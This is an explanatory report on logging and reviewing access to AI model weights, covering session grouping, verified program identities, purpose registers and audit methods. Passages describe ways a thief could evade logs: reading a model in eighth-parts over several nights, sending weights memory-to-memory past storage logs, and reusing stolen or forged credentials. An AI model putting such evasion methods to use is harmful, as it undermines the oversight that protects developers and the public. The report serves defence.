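# Making automated access to AI model weights reviewable by a company's board

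## Why model-weight logs run to millions of lines

A weight-access log records each time a program or person reads, writes, copies or decrypts the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Weights are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. Developers of advanced models have good reason to keep such logs, because anyone who obtains a full copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's consent. Programs produce far more entries than people do, and a large developer's log can grow by millions of lines a day.

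A company's board of directors appoints and supervises its senior managers. Directors typically meet several times a year and work from short written papers, and few of them are engineers, so they can't review millions of log lines themselves. Someone has to shrink the log by a factor of many thousands, and the result is useful only if it still shows any signs of a theft. How much the log can be shrunk without losing those signs depends on where its lines come from.

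### Weights, checkpoints and serving copies

The largest model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on how it built the Llama 3 models, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Meta trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each, and training also needs memory for much other data. Software therefore splits the weights into shards, each small enough to fit on one GPU, and spreads them over many machines.

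A training job is the program that adjusts the weights, running on all those processors at once. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights and anything else the job would need to resume from that point. When training ends, the company loads the finished weights onto groups of processors that answer users' requests. Each group holds a serving copy, and a popular model may have many.

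RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, made the case in *Securing AI Model Weights* for guarding the weights in particular, ahead of training data or software. A thief who takes the weights avoids the expense of training, for which RAND quoted reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, added that a thief can remove the developer's safety training. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and by RAND's count, one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice.

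RAND also saw an advantage in the size of frontier models. They run to terabytes, so copying one unnoticed is harder than copying a page of source code. But their size also makes the log longer, because programs read large files in many small pieces and each piece can add its own line. A weight-access event is one such line, recording that a program or person read, wrote, copied or decrypted part of a model's weights.

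### The jobs that touch the weights

Training writes to storage at every checkpoint. In the Llama 3 run, each processor saved its own share of the state, between 1 megabyte (MB) and 4 GB, and the bursts of writing briefly saturated a storage system built from 7,500 servers. A more recent paper from Meta, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that saves its state to remote storage every 100 training steps. A step takes about 20 seconds, so a checkpoint is due roughly every 33 minutes, or 43 times a day.

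Restarts also add to the logs. In conventional training all the processors work in lockstep, so when one fails, the whole job stops and reloads the latest checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a project with 480 processors, reports hardware problems almost every week. Meta used up to 16,384 processors for Llama 3 and counted 466 interruptions in 54 days (about 8.6 a day), including 47 that were planned. Only three required significant work by engineers, and automation handled the rest. A reviewer looking into a particular reload would therefore usually have found that no person had decided to make it.

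Failures multiply with scale. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at 100,000 processors at one failure every 18 minutes, which is 80 a day.

Once a checkpoint exists, other programs read it. An evaluation job loads the weights and tests the model. A fine-tuning job loads them, trains further on a narrower set of examples and saves the result. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of this, and at each stage its engineers also averaged the weights of models from different experiments, which meant reading several models to write one. A conversion job rewrites the weights in the format the serving software uses, often rounding the numbers to save space. Conversion is awkward to review in a log because, like a theft, it involves reading an entire model and writing a second complete copy somewhere else.

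The company also loads the weights to make a new serving copy whenever it adds machines to meet demand, replaces a broken machine or releases a new version.

The remaining job is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training job adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often run the generating and the training on separate groups of machines. Each update to the weights must then be sent to the generating machines, and expensive processors may stand idle until it arrives. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one production workload, processors stalled on these transfers for up to 27% of the running time. Engineers therefore have a strong motive to send the weights directly, bypassing the storage system, where the logging usually happens.

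### Transfers that bypass the storage log

The fastest published methods send weights directly from one machine's memory to another's. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, moved the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training processors to 128 generating processors in about 1.3 seconds, where earlier frameworks took tens or hundreds of seconds. They used remote direct memory access, in which a network card writes directly into another machine's memory. The data bypass the core of the operating system, where a security team might otherwise place a monitor, and the receiving machines "remain unaware of the transfer". The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two recent language models, also describes weights passing between processors without stopping in a machine's main memory or in remote storage.

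Some designs leave extra copies of the weights. *RLBoost* (2025) uses machines that a cloud provider can take back at short notice. Every training machine puts the full weights in a buffer in its main memory, and the generating machines fetch them from there one by one. The storage system's log would not record those buffers.

Format conversion can also be missing from the log. Jiang and colleagues convert the weights during the transfer, so the second copy first exists, already rearranged, on the receiving processors. Restarts can be missing as well. The system of Salpekar and colleagues divides the processors into groups that each hold the whole model. When one group fails, the system copies the current weights from a healthy group's memory, and it reads from storage only when the entire job reboots. A storage log from that system could record fewer restarts than one from the Llama 3 run,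 even though failures are about nine times as frequent.

Logging is still possible. In the design of Licker and colleagues, a controller program works out in advance which training processor will send which part of the model to which receiver, then gives the signal at every training step. The controller could write one line per transfer with almost no overhead. But these lines would record only what the controller ordered, so they would not show a rogue program on a training machine sending the same weights to another address. To catch such a program, the company would also need network records.

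A reviewer therefore needs to know the log's coverage, which is the percentage of places holding readable copies of the weights where usable logs are produced. If a company has ten such places and eight of them log properly, coverage is 80%. The places include storage systems, the memory of training and serving machines, buffers like those in *RLBoost*, and sometimes personal computers. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers still sometimes stored weights on researchers' laptops, although she expected the practice to shrink. Coverage is a crude measure, since it counts a laptop the same as a data centre. The list of places may also be incomplete, and a copy that nobody knows about lowers the true figure but not the reported one. Still, a count of accesses means little without coverage, because a low count for a quarter may only mean that more of the traffic moved to places the log doesn't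 cover.

### A worked example

As an example, an invented laboratory has one main model of 800 GB, close to the size of Llama 3's largest, and trains on 16,000 processors. Its storage system sends out the weights in 16 MB pieces and logs each piece, so loading the model once produces 50,000 lines (800 GB divided by 16 MB). On an average day, its programs load the model 300 times, 200 for serving and 100 for research and evaluation. The training job saves 24 checkpoints, one an hour, and restarts 8 times. Every processor writes its own shard at each checkpoint and reads it at each restart, and the example assumes one log line per write or read.

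| Activity | Access sessions a day | Log lines per session | Log lines a day | Sessions in a 90-day quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading serving copies | 200 | 50,000 | 10,000,000 | 18,000 |
| Research and evaluation loads | 100 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 | 9,000 |
| Checkpoints | 24 | 16,000 | 384,000 | 2,160 |
| Restarts | 8 | 16,000 | 128,000 | 720 |
| Total | 332 | | 15,512,000 | 29,880 |

The log grows by about 1.4 billion lines over a 90-day quarter. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would read 28,800 lines a day, so the laboratory would need 539 readers to keep up, and none of them would see enough of the log to notice a pattern.

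The total depends heavily on how the storage system logs access. Nearly 97% of the lines come from the 300 loads, because the example logs every 16 MB piece only for loads. If the system logged checkpoints the same way, and each processor saved 4 GB, the top of the Llama 3 range, a single checkpoint would add 4 million lines. Changing a logging setting could therefore multiply the number of lines several times over without any change in what the programs do, so the raw line count is a poor figure to give a board.

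Grouping events into access sessions gives a steadier count. An access session is all the weight-access events produced when one job loads or saves one copy of a model, counted as a single access. To build one, a program collects the log lines that share a job number, a model version and a direction (reading or writing), then replaces them with one record. The program needs the job number because several machines may load parts of the same copy at once, and two jobs may load the same model in the same minute. Grouping by time alone would therefore split some sessions and merge others.

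The 15,512,000 lines a day reduce to 332 sessions, about 47,000 times fewer, or 29,880 sessions a quarter. That is still too many for directors to review, and more than a small team could study closely, since one day's sessions would take nearly 28 hours at five minutes each. But a computer can now compare each session with the verified name of the program that requested access (its service identity) and the recorded reason for the access (an approved purpose), and people can investigate a few sessions in full.

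The 332 sessions include only transfers that pass through storage. One reinforcement-learning run that sent new weights from memory to memory every five minutes would add 288 transfers a day. These would almost double the actual number of transfers, but the example laboratory's storage log would not record them.

### What grouping hides

A session record with only a name, a time and a model hides anything unusual that happened during the session. Suppose a program reads one eighth of the model, generating 6,250 log lines instead of 50,000, and then stops. When the lines are grouped by session, this is one access among 332 and looks like a load that crashed. If the program reads a different eighth on each of seven more nights, it will have the whole model, and the record will show what look like eight failed loads.

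An extra copy is just as easy to miss. A job authorized to load the weights might read them twice, once for its assigned work and once to send them elsewhere. The second read would add 100,000 lines to the log, but the grouped record would still list only one session.

A reviewer can detect both cases if the session record keeps a few facts from the lines it replaces: the number of lines, the number of distinct pieces of the model accessed, the number of bytes that left the store, the machines that received them, and whether the job wrote anything. A normal load in the example accesses each of 50,000 distinct pieces once. Some innocent sessions will differ from this pattern, because a network error can make a program request the same piece twice, and a job that needs only a few layers of the model will read only those. The reviewer can therefore use these facts to identify sessions that need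 an explanation, but not to determine whether the explanation is innocent.

Some copying doesn't change the quantities in the storage log. A job can load the model normally, reading each of its 50,000 pieces once, and then copy the weights from its own memory to another machine. The storage system doesn't record the second step because it isn't involved in it. The raw log would miss this copy just as the grouped log does, so catching it requires logging transfers between machines as well.

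The laboratory should also keep the original lines after grouping them, because an investigator who doubts a session record has nowhere else to look. Space is no obstacle. At an assumed 500 bytes a line, a quarter's log comes to roughly 700 GB, less than one copy of the model. (All of this takes for granted that nobody has altered or deleted lines, which a capable intruder would certainly try to do.)

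### What current standards ask of log review

The terms AI developers use to discuss protecting weights come from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and set out five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. In Thiergart's summary, a company at Level 1 can fend off amateurs, and Level 3 addresses cybercrime syndicates and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes Level 5 as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. RAND has since published a design for data centres at that level, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), though RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software restrict their general use.

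Level 3 is the most relevant to log review, because an insider has a legitimate account and each access looks ordinary on its own. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 security controls for that level. They address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company could put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. RAND adapted them from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that covers all kinds of computer systems.

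Many of NIST's controls are sentences with blanks for each organisation to fill in. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* reproduces a selection of them in their May 2026 wording and fills in some of the blanks for cloud companies that sell to US federal agencies. Two of the controls closely match coverage. CM-12 requires an organisation to document where specified information resides, on which components, and which users can access it. For weights, this provides the list of places against which to measure coverage. AU-12 requires components to generate audit records (log entries), and FedRAMP's minimum applies to all components "where audit capability is deployed/available". Read literally, this exempts components without that capability, which may well include a memory-to-memory transfer system, so a company could meet the minimum and still have poor coverage of its weights.

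Grouping corresponds to AU-7, the control on reducing audit records to a form that people can review. AU-6 covers the review itself and requires an organisation to examine its audit records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, consider the possible impact, and report what it finds. The organisation must also adjust the level of review when credible information points to a change in risk. AU-6 leaves blanks for how often to review, what counts as unusual and who receives the findings. FedRAMP does not fill these in and refers providers to its separate rules on detecting vulnerabilities.

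Blanks are sensible in a catalogue that has to suit a small agency's payroll system as well as a cloud provider, but they leave most of the decisions to the example laboratory. It could specify a monthly review, define unusual activity as a failed password, and name the head of security as the only recipient. This would comply with the wording of AU-6, yet the laboratory's directors might never learn that the log existed. For the findings to reach the board, somebody at the laboratory has to name the board as a recipient.

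## Establishing which program read the weights

To judge an access session, reviewers need its service identity, the verified name under which a program requested access. Logs often contain unverified names. For example, whoever launches a job chooses its name, so a thief can call a job "nightly evaluation" to make it look like a real evaluation.

Other common identifiers also don't reliably show which program read the weights. A machine address shows where a request came from, but several programs may run on one machine, and an address can pass from one machine to another. A shared key is a secret, such as a long password, that several programs hold, so using it proves only that the requester is one of those programs or someone who copied the key. When a program runs under a person's user account, the log can't separate the program's actions from the person's.

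### How a program proves its identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving programs verifiable names. Each name combines a trust domain, which identifies the organisation or department that runs the identity system, with a path that identifies the program, as in "example-lab/evaluation/nightly". An authority in the trust domain signs a short digital document containing the name, and the program uses this document as its credential.

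SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, issues these credentials. If the invented laboratory used SPIRE for a nightly evaluation job, the process would work as follows.

1. An administrator registers the job with a central server. As SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains, each entry contains the name, the conditions a program must meet to receive it, and a "parent" that limits which machines may hand it out.
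2. When a machine starts up, a helper program proves to the server which machine it is running on. On a rented cloud machine, it sends an identity document from the cloud provider, and the server checks the document with the provider. Other machines can use a private key stored in a security chip.
3. The server signs credentials for the jobs registered for that machine, and the helper stores them.
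4. The evaluation job starts and requests its credential. The helper learns from the operating system which process is asking and collects facts about it, such as the user ID it runs under. Engineers call this workload attestation.
5. If the facts match a registration entry, the helper gives the job the credential for that entry.
6. The job presents the credential to the weight store. The store checks the signature and the expiry time, and checks that the job holds the private key that belongs to the credential. It then applies its access rules and writes the job's name in the log.

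(SPIFFE's own word for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI agents.)

How precisely the name identifies a program depends on the conditions in the registration entry. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, lists the digest of a program's container image among the facts SPIRE can check. A container image is a program packaged with everything it needs to run, and its digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. An entry that requires a particular digest limits the name to programs from that package, while one that requires only a user ID gives the name to every program running under that ID. The standard gives the example of an administrator who lets any process on a certain set of machines use the same identity, which is hardly more informative than a machine address. A reviewer who hears that a laboratory uses SPIFFE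 should therefore ask to see the registration entries.

Within one trust domain, a valid credential shows that the authority signed this name and that the caller holds the credential. The SPIFFE standard lets the administrator decide what the name means. It also warns that a fact in a credential may be true when the authority signs it and false when the program uses it. The standard does not require anyone to have read the program's code.

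### Tying the name to reviewed code

Suppose an engineer changes the evaluation program so that it also sends the weights to an outside machine. SPIRE would reject the new version if the registration entry required the old digest. But engineers update their programs often, and someone has to register the new digest each time. If the engineer who wrote the change can also register the new digest, the check provides little protection.

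Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a way to close this gap. Borg runs programs across Google's data centres, and Google (2019) announced Binary Authorization as a way to reduce insider risk. The description dates from May 2024, but Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still presented Binary Authorization as Google's way of verifying where its code came from.

At least one engineer other than the author must approve most changes to the source code. A locked-down build system turns the code into a program and signs a record of the sources, the settings and the digests of the result. When someone launches the program, Borg's central controller compares it with a policy for the service identity it will run under. If the program does not comply, the controller does not issue the credential, even when the person launching it has permission to do so. Another process checks at least daily for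 jobs that no longer meet their policy and notifies the service's owners.

By default, the same review covers configuration, including the options someone would otherwise type when launching a job. For weights, this may matter as much as reviewing the code, because someone could steal them with a harmless conversion program if they could change where it writes the result. Google also keeps the source code for at least 18 months, so an investigator can see what a program was built to do even months after it ran.

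The system makes it hard for one employee acting alone to run unreviewed code under a protected identity. Two employees working together could still do it, and a reviewer could miss a problem in one employee's code. Google also acknowledges that some services have exceptions, that outside developers' changes to open-source code often don't get the same review, and that staff can override the launch check in an emergency. An override requires a written justification, and the system records a snapshot of the code and alerts the security team and the service's owner.

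The most serious gap for an AI developer is that Google doesn't consider human review before launch well suited to "iterative development of machine learning code". Google uses alternative controls for that work, but the document doesn't describe them. In the example laboratory, that category could include most of the 100 daily research and evaluation loads, or 30% of all access sessions. The method suits the 200 daily loads of serving copies much better, since their code changes less often and has to be reliable anyway.

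### What the log needs to record

A service identity alone isn't enough to trace a read to a person. The table shows the other facts the example laboratory would need, with invented values for one session of the nightly evaluation job.

| Field | Invented value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Service identity | example-lab/evaluation/nightly | Signed credential |
| Credential serial number | 20417 | Signed credential |
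| Machine | rack 12, machine 7 | Network connection to the store |
| Job number | 48213 | Job scheduler |
| Code version | image digest and source revision 9c41 | Build system |
| Configuration version | revision 310 | Source repository |
| Launcher | scheduler, on a nightly timer | Job scheduler |
| Requester | the researcher who set the timer | Login system |
| Accountable person | head of evaluation | Register of service owners |

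An investigator would start with the service identity and job number, then look up the job in the scheduler's records to find which code version it ran and who or what launched it. The investigator would then use the build record for that version to find the source code and the people who wrote and approved it.

The right-hand column matters because a program can misreport its own details. If the evaluation job supplied its own job number, a malicious job could give another job's number. The laboratory should therefore take the number from the scheduler, which assigned it.

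The accountable person's name should be kept in a register, separate from the service's credential. SPIFFE gives the name of a service's owner as an example of information likely to change while a credential is still valid. The register also has to keep past entries, because an investigator looking into a session from March needs to know who owned the service in March.

Launcher and requester are separate fields because automation starts so many jobs. The example laboratory's training job restarts eight times a day. The scheduler is the launcher each time, but the requester is still the person who originally started the training run. The store needs to attach these facts only once per session, so they add 332 records a day, which is negligible next to 15.5 million log lines.

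### One credential, many jobs

Google allows several jobs to run under the same service identity, and SPIRE can also let several programs share one. If two programs on one machine meet the same conditions, SPIRE's helper gives both of them the same stored credential, so even the credential's serial number doesn't distinguish them.

Suppose the 200 jobs that load serving copies each day all use one identity. If a thief launches an extra job under that identity, the total rises to 201, and the name on the extra session is still correct. To find that session, a reviewer has to match each session's machine and start time with the scheduler's record of which job ran where, then check that someone had a reason to launch each job.

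The laboratory could avoid the problem by giving every job its own identity, but it would then have to register and retire hundreds of names a day. It would take less work to give each combination of service and model one identity and record the job number alongside it. A chatbot's serving jobs and a researcher's experiments would then at least appear under different names.

### A researcher working through a service

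Researchers often open a command line inside a running job to find out why it failed. If the job is allowed to read the weights, the researcher can usually read them too, and the log will record that read under the job's service identity.

Workload attestation doesn't catch this. The command line may run under the same user ID and from the same container image as the job, so every fact the helper checks is correct. Code review doesn't help either, because the commands the researcher types aren't in the reviewed code.

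Google limits who can launch or change jobs under a given identity, usually to the engineers who run the service. The example laboratory could add two rules. The machine would record the name of anyone who opens a command line inside a job that can read weights, and researchers who need to explore a model by hand would use a separate identity that works only with their personal login. Neither rule would prevent copying, but both would link the session to a named person. They would also slow researchers down, and some would probably look for ways around them.

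### A genuine service reading for someone else

Suppose any employee at the laboratory can use a service that converts models to other formats. An employee without access to the main model asks the service to convert it and save the result in the employee's own folder. The service has permission to read the model, so the weight store allows the read. The employee now has the weights, and the log shows a genuine service running reviewed code.

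Security engineers call this a confused deputy. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for AI agents, proposes that a program working for someone present that person's authority as well as its own. A gateway exchanges the person's login token for a narrower one that names both the person and the program. Kubernetes, which is widely used to run programs on groups of machines, can then check the request against the person's permissions and log both identities.

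If the weight store worked this way, it would refuse the employee's request, because the employee has no right to read the model. It would still approve a request from someone who has that right but whom an attacker has deceived, or whose account an attacker controls. Inspecting the wording of requests is a weak substitute. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test in which a content classifier caught only half of the attacks, because they read like ordinary requests.

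### Stolen and forged credentials

Anyone who steals a credential can impersonate the service until the credential expires. SPIFFE recommends using certificates rather than tokens where possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can present it as their own. A certificate is useless without its private key, which the program never sends. But an intruder who has taken over the program's machine may be able to get the key.

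A thief who steals a credential may be able to copy the weights before it expires, even if its lifetime is short. *What is SPIFFE?*, a glossary page from the software vendor Identra, gives SPIRE's default lifetimes as one hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens. To copy the example laboratory's 800 GB model, the thief would need a connection of about 1.8 gigabits a second to finish within an hour, or about 21 gigabits a second to finish within five minutes. Both speeds are modest for a network inside a data centre. Expiry would prevent the thief from returning the next week, but a thief who already has a complete copy would not need to.

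The machine field can expose some credential thefts. The identity server has a record of which machines it issued each credential for, so a credential used at the store from any other machine may have been stolen. An intruder who uses the credential from the original machine leaves no mismatch. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes tying a credential to a measurement of the code running in a protected part of the processor, so that other programs on the same machine can't reuse it.

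A forged credential is worse than a stolen one, because an attacker who obtains the authority's signing key can create a valid credential for any service. In 2023, the intruders known as Storm-0558 forged tokens this way to read Microsoft customers' email. A forged credential would pass all the store's checks, but the laboratory could still detect it by comparing the serial numbers in the store's log with the identity server's list of issued credentials, which wouldn't include it. This works only if the attacker can't also edit the list, so a different team should keep a copy of it.

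### When an AI agent starts the job

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to decide what to do next, and some of them now launch jobs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and automated monitoring screened every action before the agent carried it out. The number of decisions doesn't show how often those agents loaded weights, but no team of people could have approved each job.

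Agents also make it harder to say who was responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent chooses its actions while it runs, based on inputs its developer never saw, and can pass work to other agents. Suppose a researcher at the example laboratory asks an agent to compare two checkpoints. The agent gives half the task to a second agent, which launches an evaluation job that loads the weights.

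If the agents use the researcher's login, the log will look as if the researcher launched the job. If they use only their own identities, an investigator may trace the session to an agent that stopped running weeks ago, with no person attached. The log should therefore record the whole chain. The service identity belongs to the evaluation job, because that program read the weights. The second agent is the launcher, the first agent is the delegator, and the researcher is the requester.

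*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a token that could carry much of this information. It would contain the person's name, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time. An agent could pass on only part of the authority it holds. If the researcher had authorized work on two checkpoints, neither agent could use the token to load a third. The list of destinations would be especially useful for weights, because it could let a job read a model but not send it anywhere new.

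*aiAuthZ* is finer-grained and ties each call an agent makes to the person who most recently authorized the session. If a colleague resumes the researcher's agent the next morning, later calls would carry the colleague's name, even when those calls continue work the researcher requested. Under either proposal, the name identifies someone who can answer for the job but doesn't show that this person knew the job would run.

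Standards for such chains are unfinished. *AIP* (2026) reviewed four drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and found that none fully covered delegation through several agents. In one draft, the section on authorization read "TODO Security". Another used signed tokens that can't be changed after signing, so an agent passing on narrower authority has to issue a new token, which breaks the chain of signatures. *AIP* presents its own protocol as the remedy, so it may overemphasize the drafts' faults, but it also acknowledges that SPIFFE offers stronger guarantees for ordinary programs inside a company's own clusters.

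NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) listed SPIFFE among the standards under consideration and asked the public how to connect an agent's actions to a human authorization. They did not propose an answer. Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more.

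The example laboratory doesn't have to wait for a common standard. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure where programs run, which is a serious limitation for agents that work across many companies' systems. A laboratory guarding its own weights usually has that control. Its scheduler can reject any job unless the agent submitting it names a person and the chain of agents between them, and can check that chain against the laboratory's records before the job receives a credential.

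## Establishing why the weights were read

A verified service identity shows which program read the weights, but a program with permission to read them can still do so for a bad reason. Permission is a rule about who may read what. An approved purpose is a recorded reason, with an owner and an end date, for a named service identity to use a named model. Suppose a researcher at the example laboratory starts an evaluation job to copy the main model for a private project. The weight store allows the read because evaluation jobs have permission to load that model, even though nobody approved its use for the private project.

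Permissions also tend to outlast the work that justified them. A team that needed a model for a three-week experiment may still be able to read the weights a year later because nobody removed its permission.

### The purpose register

The laboratory could list all its approved purposes in a purpose register and have a program match every access session against it. The table shows an invented entry for the nightly evaluation job.

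| Field | Invented entry | How the laboratory uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Main model | Compare with the model in the session record |
| Service identity | example-lab/evaluation/nightly | Compare with the name in the signed credential |
| Task | Run the standard tests and save the scores | Compare with the job type in the scheduler's records |
| Destination | Machines in racks 12 and 13, with no weights saved elsewhere | Compare with the machines that received the weights |
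| Volume | One load a night of 50,000 pieces (800 GB) | Compare with the pieces, bytes and number of sessions |
| Owner | Head of evaluation | Ask this person about doubtful sessions |
| Approver | Head of security | Confirm that the owner did not approve the entry alone |
| End date | 31 December | Compare with the time of the session |

The matching would work as follows.

1. The program finds the entries that name the session's service identity and model.
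2. It drops any entry that had expired when the session began.
3. It compares the machines that received the weights with the destinations in the entry.
4. It compares the session's size with the volume in the entry, and counts how many sessions have already used that entry in the same period.
5. It looks up the job number in the scheduler's records and checks that the job was of the kind the entry describes.

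A session is matched if it passes every step for at least one entry, and unexplained if it matches no approved purpose. The laboratory has to keep old versions of the entries, because otherwise somebody could widen an entry after a session to make the session match.

The share of sessions that match an entry depends heavily on how broadly people write the entries. An entry for "research" that allowed any destination and any volume would match almost everything a research identity did, including a theft. If entries are very narrow, researchers who load weights 100 times a day must seek approval for each load, which leaves little time for other work. A reasonable compromise is one entry per project, which might allow 30 loads a week for six weeks on a named group of machines.

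### Declared, typed or inferred

The register relies on people declaring purposes in advance. Byun and Li considered this and two other methods for customer databases in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. A company can register each application with a purpose, require users to state a purpose with every request, or have the system infer the purpose from the circumstances.

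Registration suits programs that do only one thing. Byun and Li point out that it does not work for complex applications that read data for several purposes. It would work for the nightly evaluation job, but not for a general research tool that can test, fine-tune or convert a model. The laboratory would have to split such a tool into several service identities or find out what each job did.

Asking users to type in a reason is easy to set up, but it depends entirely on their honesty. Byun and Li chose this method and added a check. A user states a purpose with each database query, and the system confirms that the user's role may claim it, sometimes under further conditions such as office hours. This stops a shipping clerk from claiming a marketing purpose, but it can't stop a marketing employee from claiming one and then using the data for something else. For programs, a typed reason is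 even weaker, because whoever writes the job can have it supply the same sentence every time.

Inferring the purpose of an access needs no extra work from the user. If someone in the shipping department uses the shipping application to look up an address during working hours, the purpose is probably shipping. The difficulty is making such inferences accurately and quickly enough.

Byun and Li also arranged purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones, and their rule for prohibitions would be useful in a register. The permitted set contains the allowed purposes and everything below them, minus the prohibited purposes and everything above or below those. For example, if "research" has two branches, "evaluation" and "conversion", and an entry allows research but prohibits conversion, only evaluation is permitted. A job submitted with the purpose "research" fails the check, so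 nobody can avoid the prohibition by giving a vague purpose.

The best arrangement for the example laboratory is probably to declare each program's purpose in advance, check it against records that other systems already keep, and use typed reasons only for people and emergencies.

### What a log can show about purpose

All these methods treat a purpose as a label, and *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) identifies it as a serious problem that such labels have no meaning behind them. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz, Datta and Wing propose that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning how to achieve that purpose.

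The main example is a physician who takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends it to his own private practice for analysis. The hospital allows this only for treatment, but the physician also profits from it. In this example, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the physician has to send it for analysis, which produces a diagnosis 80% of the time.

An auditor works out what a physician who cared only about treatment would do. In the model, a diagnosis is worth 12, discounted for each step of delay. With an illustrative discount of 10% a step, diagnosing straight after the X-ray is worth 10.8, while sending the X-ray away first reduces the value to 9.72. If the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the physician still sent it away, the auditor can conclude that he did so for a reason other than treatment.

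If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the right choice whether the physician wanted to treat the patient or collect the fee, so a reviewer can't tell his motive from the log. Tschantz and colleagues say the physician then has "tenable deniability". Failing to reach a diagnosis wouldn't count against him either, because an action can be for a purpose it never achieves.

The general test compares two sets of courses of action. *L* contains all those that could have produced the log, and *P* contains all those that someone planning only for the approved purpose might have followed. If *L* and *P* have nothing in common, the person broke the rule. If they overlap, the approved purpose remains possible. Even if all of *L* is in *P*, the auditor hasn't proved compliance, because the same actions may fit another purpose equally well.

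A single weight-access event is therefore very weak evidence of purpose. A log line showing that the evaluation job read one piece of the main model at 2 a.m. is consistent with a plan to test the model, steal it, or do many other things. The reviewer learns more from what happened next. If the job loaded all 50,000 pieces and then ended normally without running a test, loading the model contributed nothing to an evaluation. If it ran the tests and saved the scores, evaluation and theft both remain possible explanations.

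Some rules are easier to confirm. Tschantz and colleagues distinguish rules that allow an action only for a particular purpose from rules that forbid it for a particular purpose. An auditor can confirm that someone obeyed the second kind when the logged actions could not have been part of any plan for the forbidden purpose. For example, if complete network records show that nothing left the evaluation machines, then the job did not send the weights to an outside buyer. However, the records may be incomplete because they cover only some of the places that hold the weights.

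The method also assumes that people choose the best plan available, but people make mistakes, so an auditor will sometimes suspect an honest person who was inefficient. An engineer who carelessly writes an evaluation job that loads the model twice would fail the test. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that purpose may work better as a guide for writing practical internal rules than as something to enforce directly. They also argue that the difficulty of proving motives justifies rules that prohibit conflicts of interest and divide duties between people. This is why the register limits destinations and volumes, which a computer can check, and why someone other than the owner approves each entry.

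### Explaining hospital accesses from other records

The best available test of inferring the purpose of an access from records comes from medicine. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) studied a week of accesses to electronic patient records at the University of Michigan Health System. The log had about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. It recorded who opened which record, when, and what they did, but not why.

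Hospitals find it hard to restrict access in advance. Medical students can change departments as often as once a week, and refusing a doctor access can harm a patient. Fabbri and LeFevre also thought that typing a reason for every access would burden staff, so they looked instead for a chain of database records connecting the patient to the user. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why Dr. Dave opened Alice's record. A general pattern, such as "the patient had an appointment with the user", can explain thousands of accesses.

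The researchers began with appointments, visits and documents, then added laboratory, medication and radiology records because many unexplained accesses came from departments that served the whole hospital. They also wrote a program that searched for patterns explaining at least 1% of the accesses it examined. It found 277 patterns in the first six days of data, few enough for an administrator to review.

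Appointments usually named a doctor but not the nurses who worked with that doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore grouped users who often opened the same patients' records. The program could then explain a nurse's access by the patient's appointment with a doctor in the nurse's group. They formed the groups from six days of the log and tested them on the seventh. The data did not name staff, but department codes suggested that the groups were sensible. For example, one group was mostly cancer centre staff.

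| Explanations allowed | Accesses tested | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document involving the user, or an earlier access by the same user | All, full week | 90% |
| Appointment, visit or document involving the user | First accesses only, full week | About 11% |
| All of the above, plus inferred groups | All, seventh day | Over 94% |
| Shortest patterns found by the program, using all the records | First accesses only, seventh day | About 34% |
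| Longer patterns that use the groups | First accesses only, seventh day | 73% |

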